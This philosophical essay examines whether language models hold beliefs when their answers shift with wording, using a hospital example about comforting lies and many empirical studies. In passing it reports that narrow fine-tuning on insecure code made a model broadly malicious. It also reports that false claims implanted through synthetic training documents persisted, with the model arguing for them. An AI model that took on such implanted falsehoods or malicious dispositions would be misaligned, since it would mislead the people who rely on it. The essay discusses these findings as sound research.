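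To illustrate this rule, suppose a researcher asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions in eight wordings each and gets 800 answers. If she assumes one believer, she has to list 100 beliefs plus the answers that don't fit, say 60, for 160 entries. If she assumes a separate believer for each wording, she has to list 800 beliefs, as many as there are answers. Now suppose she repeats the test with the model speaking as a villain who rejects everything the assistant accepts. To cover all 1,600 answers, she would need 100 beliefs and at least 800 exceptions if she assumed one believer, but only 200 beliefs and a short list of exceptions if she assumed two.

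So the rule counts the villain and the assistant as separate believers, but treats the effects of wording as inconsistencies within one believer. This fits what happens when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code. The model can become malicious on subjects unrelated to code, including whom it would invite to dinner. A change of character alters many answers together, while replacing "wrong" with "unacceptable" mainly alters answers to questions containing those words. If a formal style changed a model's answers on a hundred unrelated subjects, the rule would favour treating the model in that style as a separate believer, which would be reasonable.

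The rule also allows for separate instances where they have different information. If the manager mentions that Mr Hall has moved to another ward, only that instance has this information. Beckmann and Butlin use the same idea to defend the model-persona view. Two users might tell the same character incompatible things about recent events, so that a single mind believes both *p* and not-*p*. Beckmann and Butlin answer that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the different beliefs. But this defence doesn't cover the case of the family and the manager, who used different words but told the model nothing new about comforting lies.

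How well the rule works for personas depends on whether models have distinct characters. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study of three open models that played 275 roles. In one model, four dimensions of internal activity accounted for 70% of the differences between the roles, but another model needed 19 to account for the same share. Beckmann and Butlin say there is partial evidence that characters occupy separate regions with natural boundaries between them. If the characters blend into each other instead, the number of believers will depend on how the researcher divides them.

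### Answering for a conversation that has ended

On the status version of the commitment view, a believer must be able to defend or withdraw what it said. An instance can do this during the conversation, and often afterwards. If the family reopens the saved conversation the next day, a server runs the same weights over the transcript and, according to Beckmann and Butlin, recreates essentially the same internal states. The family can then ask why the lie was wrong and expect an answer from the same believer that called it wrong.

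If the company has replaced the model overnight, Chalmers would say that the same conversational partner continues, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's view a new mind finds an assertion in the transcript that it never made. The new mind could still take responsibility for the claim, as a new minister does for a predecessor's promise, but doing so would not show what it would have said itself.

None of this addresses the family's complaint that the model told the manager the opposite. The family and the manager spoke to different instances. Each instance could truthfully say that it didn't make the other's statement, just as a nurse could about something a colleague said on another shift. If the model-persona view is right, the assistant persona could be held responsible for what was said in both conversations, but then it made both statements, and step 2 is true after all.

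## Does it help to count only the answers a model endorses on reflection?

Suppose the family learns what the model told the ward manager and asks it to explain. The model will probably reconsider and settle on one of the two answers. A defender of the commitment view can then say that the earlier answers were offhand and so not yet avowals. For Moran, someone who avows a belief is making up her mind, and a quick yes or no may not involve that. On this revised view, the model believes what it reflectively endorses, meaning what it stands by after considering its other answers and the reasons for and against.

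On this repair, step 3 of the objection is false, because an answer that survives reflection is a better candidate for the belief than one that doesn't. We often judge people's beliefs this way. If a man mutters that all politicians are crooks and then remembers that his sister is on the town council, he will usually take it back, and few of his friends would say he had believed it.

A related idea in moral philosophy is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. As *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes it, a person revises her principles and judgements about cases until they no longer conflict. The paper applies the idea to language models and links it to more accurate answers. But a belief can be false, so counting only the answers a model endorses on reflection doesn't require those answers to be accurate, only that the model's revisions settle on a definite answer.

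### A test for endorsement

A researcher could test for reflective endorsement in four steps:

1. Ask the question about the nurse in eight wordings and save the replies, with the model's reasons.
2. Show a new instance some of the conflicting replies, say that they came from the same model, and ask it to weigh the reasons and settle the matter.
3. Repeat this many times, changing which replies it sees, their order, the wording of the request to reflect, and whether the final question uses "wrong" or "acceptable".
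4. Compare the verdicts.

If nearly all the verdicts agree that the lie is wrong, the model endorses that claim. If the verdict depends on which reply came first, the conflict remains after reflection. The verdicts could also split evenly under every condition, which would mean the model is reliably undecided. Changing the final question guards against mistaking a tendency to say "no" for convergence.

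*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a similar design to measure how well models reflect. A model gives several answers independently, criticises each one separately, and then reads all the answers and criticisms before writing a revised answer. Independence matters because seeing an earlier answer would give the model an implicit hint for the next one. A convergence test would have to repeat the whole procedure from different starting answers.

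### Starting from one's own answer

Seeing its earlier answer can make a model much less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt let the model change its answer, sometimes after advice from another (fictitious) model. Half of these prompts showed the model's first answer and half replaced it with "xx". Averaged over the kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When the model could see its first answer and got no advice, it never switched. People also favour options they have already chosen, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

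A model like this would fail a test that showed it one answer at a time. Each instance would endorse the answer it started from, whether "wrong" or "acceptable", and the researcher would have two reflective beliefs instead of two offhand ones. Showing the model both answers should remove most of the starting answer's advantage. But Gemma 3 12B is a small model, and the latitudes of obscure cities give it little to reflect on.

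The results were more encouraging for Huang's moral dilemmas. Reasoning before answering removed most of the effect of wording in Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it saw none of its other answers. I would guess that showing the model its conflicting answers would help further.

Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's belief stays the same as its context grows, for example during long reasoning, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that a lack of ability couldn't be mistaken for inconsistency. Further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent, but larger size alone did not. The models with this training also made more logical errors, so a model can be consistent without reasoning well.

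### Do the reasons do any work?

Reflective endorsement would be an odd basis for belief if the reasons a model considers did not influence its verdict. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether the reason a model gives for a choice is the one that best explains that choice. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open 14-billion-parameter models, each with and without extended reasoning. In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs. The prompt rated each drug low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each was better than the other on at least one of these attributes. The model picked a drug and named the attribute that mattered most.

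For each model and setting, Freedman and Toni used the choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight each attribute carried:

logit Pr(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β*d*, summed over the four attributes

Here *d* is the number of levels by which drug A beats drug B on an attribute, and β is that attribute's weight. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 0.4 for durability and 0.9 for safety, and β₀ is 0. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety, and the drugs tie on adherence. The contributions are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.9, which add up to 1.4, so the model should choose A about 80% of the time. Efficacy contributes most, so if the model chooses A and says that durability mattered most, its stated reason doesn't match the contributions.

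On 100 new problems for each of three subjects, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the models named the attribute with the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two contributions were close. In the quarter of cases where they were closest, the models named a different attribute 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since they almost never named the symmetry of the packaging when Freedman and Toni substituted it for durability.

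They then took 314 cases in which the attribute the formula picked out differed from the one the model had named. Deleting the formula's attribute from the prompt changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. So the stated reason had some influence on the choice, but usually less than the attribute the formula picked out.

A commitment theorist can reply that someone who gives a reason is justifying her choice, not reporting what caused it. When Falvey's colleague asked why he thought the dissertation was ready, the colleague wanted to hear about the dissertation. Psychologists have also known since the 1970s that people are poor at reporting the causes of their own behaviour and often make up explanations. This is a fair reply to the charge that the model misdescribes itself. It is a weaker defence of the repair, which prefers the reflective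 answer because the speaker has weighed the reasons. If a consideration other than the stated reasons mostly determined the answer, the weighing gives us less reason to prefer it.

Freedman and Toni also tried a slower method. They asked a fresh instance to score how decisive each attribute was, and a program added up the scores for each drug. When they varied the order of the attributes and the labels of the drugs, two of these verdicts on the same problem agreed 83.8% of the time, compared with 73.3% for direct choices. But the slower method's usual verdict matched the formula's prediction on only 73.8% of problems, while the usual direct choice matched it on 87.0%. A more deliberate procedure can therefore make verdicts converge without bringing them closer to what guides the model's decisions. Someone running the convergence test on the hospital's model would also want to check that its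 letters follow the verdict. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. It compares the values models say they would encourage with the advice they give, both immediately and after four steps of reasoning, and reports that the reasoning fails to align the two.

### Claims that survive scrutiny

Reflection might still separate what a model believes from what it merely goes along with. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and then had it scrutinise them. They introduced the claims in different ways, including a persuasive system prompt and training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted.

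The researchers then told the model that someone had trained it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, or had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns. The model often abandoned claims it had been given only in a prompt. It kept most of the claims it had learned in training, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them. It more readily gave up trained claims that flatly contradicted basic science.

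This is the best evidence for the repair. Both methods led the model to use the false claims in practical tasks, so the difference between them would have been missed without scrutiny of its first answers. The claims that survived could be beliefs despite being false, since a child who learns from a bad textbook also ends up with real beliefs. A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but repeated push-back still overturned the claims more easily than those from document training.

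Slocum and colleagues asked another model, Qwen3-32B, to think critically for increasing lengths, up to about 1,200 tokens, and its support for the trained-in claims hardly changed. Once it had taken a position early in its reasoning, whether true or false, it rarely reversed it. This may be because the model has a settled belief, or because it uses the rest of its reasoning to defend whatever it happened to say first. Telling these apart requires several runs with different openings.

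One of their examples poses a problem for counting only the answers a model endorses on reflection. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems. When they asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Both tasks called for thought, yet the model's answers conflicted.

### Recognising one's own words

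To stand by an earlier answer, a speaker arguably has to recognise it as her own. The participants in the Swedish park often did not notice when the experimenters had reversed their answers. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless preferences, such as independent games versus blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to seven paraphrases of the question. They then inserted text in which the model seemed to favour the opposite option.

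Claude Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never labeled its own text as foreign. It also often returned to its usual preference without detecting anything wrong. This is slight evidence for convergence, because the model reached the same answer from a starting point that pushed it the other way.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) examines how a model tells its own words from someone else's. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. He then repeated the test, but added the network's activity pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence. The model now called the word an accident less often, and sometimes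 made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no such effect. The model's answer apparently depended on whether the word matched what it had been about to say.

Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. In a separate test, he told the model that he might plant a thought in its network. It detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time, though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that even the successes show introspection. They added trials in which they left the network unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Open models such as Llama-3.1-70B often reported a planted thought in these trials too, so the models may only have been detecting that something was unusual.

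Zakharova raises a more basic objection in *Missing the Subject*. She argues that introspection takes time and so requires a subject that lasts, and she agrees with Birch that a written record of a conversation can't supply one. A fictional character's diary may read like introspection even though no one is introspecting. She adds that even if we accept a subject that exists only for a moment, a model's reports about itself would still rest on the wrong kind of information. If I feel hungry, I can't wonder whether the hungry person is me. But a model that judges its own state from a transcript could make the same judgement about another model's transcript, so it is always an open question whether the state is its own.

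Her first argument is weaker if Beckmann and Butlin are right that a conversation also carries internal states forward from one word to the next. Lindsey's result counts at least partly against the second argument. The model's reports about whether it had meant the word "bread" differed depending on whether he had added the pattern for that word, even though the transcript was identical. So its reports sometimes depend on more than public text.

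The repair may not require this kind of introspection. Singh and colleagues criticize the idea that a model inspects its own hidden states, and they set aside transparency, the method Moran relies on. A model can think about patients and honesty without inspecting its hidden states, and it can read its other answers as text. But it may lack a reason to treat those answers as its own. In the convergence test, a new instance reads what eight others wrote, which is more like weighing other people's answers than reconsidering one's own.

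### Another prompt

The main difficulty is that a request to reflect is itself a prompt. "Are you sure?" suggests that the answer was wrong, while "Explain why you said this" suggests that it was right. If the model's verdict on its answer depends on the request, the defender has to say which request reveals the belief. She could ask the model to reflect on its conflicting verdicts, but the wording of that request could also affect the result, as could the wording of any further request.

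Wording matters when researchers ask a model to reflect. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that cues such as "wait" and "check" made models' reasoning more accurate than neutral text did. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that when researchers ask a model whether it has noticed tampering, a bias towards "yes" distorts the answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which repeated Lindsey's planted-thought test on open models, found that the results were highly sensitive to the prompt, although some evidence of introspection remained after its controls.

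The defender can reply that the regress is only a threat if the verdicts keep differing. If every reasonable request leads to the same verdict, she doesn't have to choose between them. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose each round of reflection preserves a share *k* of the existing gap between wordings, and the wording of the new request adds a gap of its own, *g*:

new gap = *k* × old gap + *g*

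In the invented example of the eight prompts, the gap between the "wrong" wordings and the others was 0.58. If *k* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.05, the gap falls to 0.34 after one round, then to 0.22 and 0.16, and it levels off at *g* / (1 − *k*), or 0.10. If *g* is zero, the gap disappears, and the regress does no harm. If *k* is 1, reflection doesn't narrow the gap. Researchers could estimate *k* and *g* for a real model, and they would probably find different values for different questions.

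Human reflection also starts from some question in some frame of mind, and the starting point can affect the conclusion. A woman may reach one conclusion about a comforting lie after talking to a priest and another after talking to a nurse. We still accept that reflection can reveal what people think. We stop reflecting when going over the matter again no longer changes the answer, and if the answer keeps changing, we say that the person can't make up her mind. The defender can say the same about a model.

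She can't relax the standard much further, though. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that stability under reflection justifies a moral view, and that the process need not lead to one predictable outcome. That is reasonable for justification, since two thoughtful people may reach different but equally defensible views. But if the same model settles firmly on "wrong" after one request and just as firmly on "acceptable" after another, reflection hasn't settled which it believes.

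Suppose the hospital's auditor runs the test and nearly every verdict is that comforting lies are wrong. She can then say that the model believes this, and that its answer to the manager was a slip and probably not a lie, since the model gives that answer whenever someone uses the manager's wording. This may not satisfy the manager, who asked a plain question, got an unqualified answer and instructed his nurses based on it, without being told that the answer wouldn't count until the model had thought it over.

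## Can a speaker be committed to claims that contradict each other?

On the status version of the commitment view, the ward manager's complaint is easy to understand, because the model became answerable for its answer when it gave it, whatever it might have said after more thought. But if the same believer also spoke to the family, it is answerable for the opposite claim too. People get into the same position quite often, though Step 5 of the objection treats it as a hopeless result. A man who promises to meet one friend in Leeds at noon and another in York at noon has made two promises, and neither is cancelled because he can't keep both. A defender can say that a speaker who makes two contradictory claims is likewise committed to both.

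In *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?*, Laurier denies that commitments work like obligations, so the comparison with promises proves little by itself. But even without that comparison, Brandom's rules for keeping score allow a speaker to be committed to claims that contradict each other.

### Anna contradicts herself

On Monday, Anna tells the ward meeting that it is wrong for a nurse to tell a dying patient a comforting lie (claim *p*). On Friday, with Ben in the room, she tells a patient's daughter that there is nothing wrong with such a lie. Ben's score for her changes as follows.

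| | Committed to *p* | Entitled to *p* | Committed to not-*p* | Entitled to not-*p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Monday's meeting | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| After Friday's remark | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| If she withdraws Friday's claim | Yes | If she can defend it | No | No |
| If she withdraws Monday's claim | No | No | Yes | If she can defend it |
| If she withdraws neither | Yes | No | Yes | No |

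Anna's remark on Friday commits her to not-*p* without removing her commitment to *p*. She loses her entitlement to *p* and never gains any to not-*p*, because each commitment rules out entitlement to the other claim. Colleagues who have been repeating *p* on her authority now need another reason for it.

Ben can challenge her, and she then has to resolve the conflict. She might withdraw one claim or modify one, for example by explaining that on Monday she meant only patients who had asked for the truth. If she insists on both, Ben leaves both on her score and stops taking her word for either. Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as using one's authority to make oneself responsible, and one's entitlement to the claim is always open to question.

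How a speaker regains entitlement is less clear. Schaefer, in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, describes someone who learns that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety can fly. She has to give this up when she learns Tweety is a penguin, but can conclude it again when she learns Tweety has a jetpack. Schaefer argues that Brandom's account doesn't allow this recovery. If Schaefer is right, Anna may have trouble repairing the conflict by adding information. Withdrawing a claim seems safer, because it removes the commitment that blocked her entitlement.

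Contradictions raise another problem, because Anna is committed to the consequences of her claims, and in standard logic a contradiction implies everything. From *p* it follows that either *p* is true or the moon is made of cheese. Together with not-*p*, this implies that the moon is made of cheese. Ben shouldn't count that among her commitments. Some logicians reject one of the steps, but Ben could instead stop drawing conclusions from the two claims together until Anna has dealt with the conflict.

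If these rules are right, only a believer can contradict themselves. Ben's challenge has force because Anna is committed to both claims. If she had only read one of them off a worksheet, she would have no contradiction to fix. The defender concludes that a model's conflicting answers show that it has beliefs but fails to keep them consistent.

### Being at fault and being answerable

This conclusion relies on Hofweber and colleagues' distinction between an irrational believer and an arational thing, such as a toaster, to which norms of rationality don't apply. The relevant norm is coherence among beliefs held at the same time. On their account, it requires someone with contradictory beliefs to change them, but may not specify how. Ben's demand is similar, since he doesn't mind which claim Anna gives up.

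They argue that a model falls under this norm if training for truthfulness has made truth a standard for its internal states. The 800 answers to the eight invented prompts about the nurse split 432 to 368, so if there is a true answer, at least 46% of them were false, whichever answer that is. A model with truth as its standard has therefore failed to meet it, while a model that only imitates text might have made no mistake.

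Hofweber and colleagues suggest that, besides training for truthfulness, developers could curate the pretraining text or change the nature of the model itself. But they warn against crediting something with beliefs just because people can learn from it. For example, people can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow doesn't know anything about animals.

Even if a model's states should be judged by whether they are true, the status version also requires the model to be answerable for what it says. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is faulty, but it doesn't owe anyone a correction. Being answerable seems to require that others can hold the speaker to what it said earlier, that the speaker has something to lose by being wrong, and that it has some understanding that making a claim means vouching for it.

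### Holding a model to its word

Ben could challenge Anna because she both attended Monday's meeting and spoke on Friday. An instance of the model is present for both statements only if they occur in the same conversation, and the family and the manager had separate conversations. The defender therefore has to treat the persona or the weights as the speaker, but neither keeps a record of earlier statements.

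Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks this is a symptom of models not being responsible under norms, by which he means that they don't recognise their claims as their own commitments. He does think they are sensitive to norms, because they adjust their output to fit them, and that this makes them real participants in conversation. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then says he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the right town. But if a user corrects a model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a new instance may make the same mistake. Leighton takes this to show that the model never really revised anything.

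A speaker can make a commitment and then fail to keep it. A patient with severe amnesia who takes back an unkind remark has taken it back, even if she makes it again tomorrow. In the blog post *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, Milco lists this kind of memory loss among the ways a person might drop out of the game of giving reasons. Another is to have such an unstable identity that one always seems to be playing but can't actually make a commitment. A persona that tells one visitor something is wrong and tells the next it is acceptable may be like this.

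Developers could give the model a record of its earlier answers. Leighton replies that retrieving a statement is different from owning it. To own its earlier reasoning, a model would have to identify it as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says next, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict. If a model with such a record noticed by itself that it had given the family and the manager opposite answers, wrote to both with a correction, and kept to it, it would seem to meet all three conditions. Leighton could still say that it had only learned a pattern, because he thinks ownership requires self-consciousness. But Brandom's scorekeeper judges Anna by her claims and how she defends them, without looking inside her head, so someone who relies on Brandom needs a further argument for requiring self-consciousness.

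### Something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They allow that fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs this function, but argue that current models still can't be sanctioned.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out what Butlin and Viebahn mean by this:

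- Other people keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Hospital staff can learn that a model contradicts itself, and human ratings in training have already shaped its answers. But on Butlin and Viebahn's account, the model still doesn't make assertions, because losing credibility does it no harm. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report bad readings. People track its reliability and it responds, but it still doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees. They think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of trust to be bad for it.

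Butlin and Viebahn's article was accepted in April 2024, before models commonly worked as agents. A model that arranges shifts by messaging nurses will fail at its task if the nurses stop believing it, and it may change its approach when it notices this. That gives it some stake in being believed, though Butlin and Viebahn could fairly ask whether having a task is the same as caring about it.

Williams and Bayne respond by treating assertion as a matter of degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo. She may not meet every condition for assertion either, since losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. They call such speakers proto-asserters and include chatbots in the same broad category. The self-calibrating thermometer doesn't belong there, because it can't defend or explain a reading, or switch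 between stating something and telling a story.

Describing chatbots as proto-asserters is plausible, but it weakens the defender's reply. If a toddler says "zoo" and then "no zoo", her father looks for a ticket in her coat pocket rather than accusing her of contradicting herself or asking her to withdraw a claim. We tend to treat a proto-asserter's words as evidence of what happened or what she thinks, and a commitment theorist had hoped to avoid treating answers that way.

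A person or organisation might take responsibility for what the model says. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he is responsible for what she says in the shop. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot usually has no one in the father's position. A hospital that endorses everything its model says would be a clearer case of someone taking responsibility. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) argues that organisations must take responsibility for a system's "commitments" because the system can't suffer the consequences itself. The family and the manager would then have someone to complain to, and the hospital could correct the record. But the contradictory commitments would belong to the hospital, and so would the beliefs if belief is commitment.

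### Knowing a rule about what people can say

The remaining condition is that the speaker has some grasp that asserting something means vouching for it. Zheng and colleagues' study of Moore's paradox is relevant because most of the twelve models they tested could tell an assertion from a recitation. Rewording the paradoxical sentences made little difference to the results, so the models had not just memorised the wording.

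Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They asked each model what a woman named Robin could say in various situations, and separately, which situations she could be in if she had said a particular thing. The two sets of answers should fit together. If *s* is a situation and *u* is what Robin says, a listener who reasons about her should follow

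Pr(*s* | *u*) ∝ Pr(*s*) × Pr(*u* | *s*)

If Robin would never say *u* in situation *s*, the second factor on the right is zero, and the listener should rule out *s* on hearing *u*.

Suppose Robin has read the inspection report on a glass skywalk and knows that all the evidence indicates it is safe, but whenever she looks down, she can't help believing that it will break. When asked what someone in this position could say, the models chose only the statement of her belief, that the skywalk isn't safe. To be consistent, they should have ruled out this situation for a speaker who says "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Instead, they accepted it as possible, and reasoning before answering made such mismatches more frequent. The models often cited Moore's paradox in their reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their reasoning traces.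 Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

Mentioning Moore doesn't discredit the models, since a philosophy student would mention him too. Their judgement about what Robin might mean is also defensible. On one account of assertion, a speaker may assert what her evidence supports, so Robin could say the odd sentence about the skywalk. But this judgement doesn't fit what the same models said about how she would speak. Eleven of the twelve models have publicly available weights and only Haiku 5.5 is proprietary, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

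The study is also about Robin, not the models' own claims. A person can vouch for what she says without being able to explain how assertion works, and a linguist who can explain it may still be careless about her own promises. A more relevant test would be to show the hospital's model that it told the family one thing and the manager another, and see whether it treats both statements as needing a defence. Several newer models repair contradictions when a user presses them, which is some evidence of a practical grasp of assertion, at least within a conversation.

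### Are models in the game at all?

Some critics think that no evidence of this kind could help show that a model is committed to a claim. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that in a conversation with a model, only the human judges what is correct, answers for what is said and decides what to do with it. On his account, being committed means holding a position in a practice where people can challenge and sanction one another. Since this position is not an ability, a more capable model is no closer to having it.

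If Fenoglio is right, a model that gave the same answer under every wording would still have no commitments and so, on the commitment view, no beliefs. His argument would therefore replace the objection from unstable answers rather than support it.

But people can give someone a position. New doctors gain the standing to make a diagnosis partly because their colleagues start treating them as having it. Even if hospital staff and the model challenged each other's claims, and each side changed its mind when it lost the argument, Fenoglio would still say that the model faces no consequences when others stop trusting it. This is close to Butlin and Viebahn's point about interests. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the necessary position.

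Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, rejects the comparison with toddlers. He argues that a toddler partly grasps the norms for drawing one claim from another, whereas a model responds to statistical norms about which tokens occur together. He calls its outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitments. This argument infers what a system can do from how it was trained, an inference that Millière and Buckner reject. A model that learned from statistics might still have learned which claims support which others. Sambrotta's better point is that fluent behaviour can't by itself show that someone is bound by a norm. But the same is true of people, and we normally settle whether they are bound by holding them to what they say.

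*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) suggests changing the theory instead. Philosophers developed their accounts of assertion with human speakers in mind, and a more abstract account might include machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to produce such an account and show that it is better than the existing ones. This demand is reasonable, because a defender who redefines commitment to include models, without showing that her account is better, has shown only that models are committed in her new sense.

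### What the score doesn't predict

Suppose the defender is right about all of this, and the hospital's model is committed to both *p* and not-*p*. The manager then knows what he can complain about, but he still doesn't know how the model will answer the next visitor. To predict that, he needs to know how often the model gives each answer for each wording of the question, and the score doesn't include those rates.

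The score may not even distinguish a reliable model from an unreliable one. If the speaker is the persona or the weights, one slip in any conversation puts a contradictory claim on the record. Suppose a model names the right capital of France in 99.9% of its answers and denies it in the rest. The probability of at least one denial in *n* independent answers is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

After 5,000 answers, the chance that the model is committed to a contradiction about Paris would be over 99%, as it would be for a model that got the question wrong half the time. Anna can avoid a contradiction by saying on Monday that she misspoke on Friday. One instance of the model can't correct another's answer this way unless someone shows it the transcript. Counting each instance as a separate speaker would leave most speakers' records free of contradictions, but then the family and the manager would again be complaining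 about two different speakers.

If the model believes both *p* and not-*p*, it is also hard to say whether its answers are honest, because it believes each answer and also believes that answer is false. The auditor could call all of the model's answers about comforting lies honest, or call them all dishonest, with equal justification.

Liars cause another problem for the status version. A nurse who says she locked the drug cupboard, knowing that she didn't, has to defend or withdraw her claim just as an honest nurse would, so she is committed to a claim she doesn't believe. The defender must therefore say that belief is a commitment the speaker makes sincerely. We judge people's sincerity partly by what else they say and do, such as whether the nurse hurries back to the cupboard. If the defender looks for similar evidence in the model, she will again be searching for a steady state behind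 its answers. The defender could instead count an answer as sincere unless there is some sign that the speaker meant to mislead. Both of the model's answers would then count as sincere, but this condition is much weaker than the one we apply to people.

### Belief and acceptance

One response is that the word "belief" covers two things. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it. To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do, whether or not it feels true. Acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary, so a judge who has excluded a confession may feel sure that the defendant is guilty, yet decide to accept for the purposes of the trial that he is innocent.

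Acceptance resembles commitment in that someone who accepts some premises should also accept what follows from them, while a person can easily fail to believe the consequences of her beliefs. Distinguishing commitment from belief therefore helps with the problem that the status version seemed to imply that everyone believes the theorems of arithmetic. Someone who accepts the axioms is committed to a theorem she has never heard of, but she need not already believe it. Skovgaard Olsen treats a related puzzle in a similar way, using Brandom's distinction between acknowledged commitments and those that merely follow from them.

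Commitment differs from acceptance, however, because it is a standing a person has in relation to others, not a policy she may keep to herself. The nurse who lied about the cupboard is committed to a claim that she neither believes nor accepts.

Cohen's terms fit a language model only loosely. If models feel nothing, they have no beliefs in his sense, however stable their answers are. They may have something more like acceptance. After telling the manager that comforting lies are acceptable, an instance might draft guidance for nurses on that basis, while the instance that spoke to the family might help them write a complaint that assumes the opposite. Accepting different things in different settings is not always a fault. The judge has a reason to set the confession aside, but the model switched premises because the wording changed, which is a poor reason to adopt a policy.

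We can keep Cohen's general idea but divide the notions more usefully. What a speaker believes can mean what others may hold her to, or what she is disposed to affirm and act on across many situations. We seldom need to separate these senses for Anna, because most of what she is answerable for is also what she will say next week. If models can be answerable at all, a defender of the original equation can keep it in the first sense, and each of the model's conflicting answers then counts as a belief. In the second sense, an answer expresses a belief only if the model would also give it when the question was worded differently.
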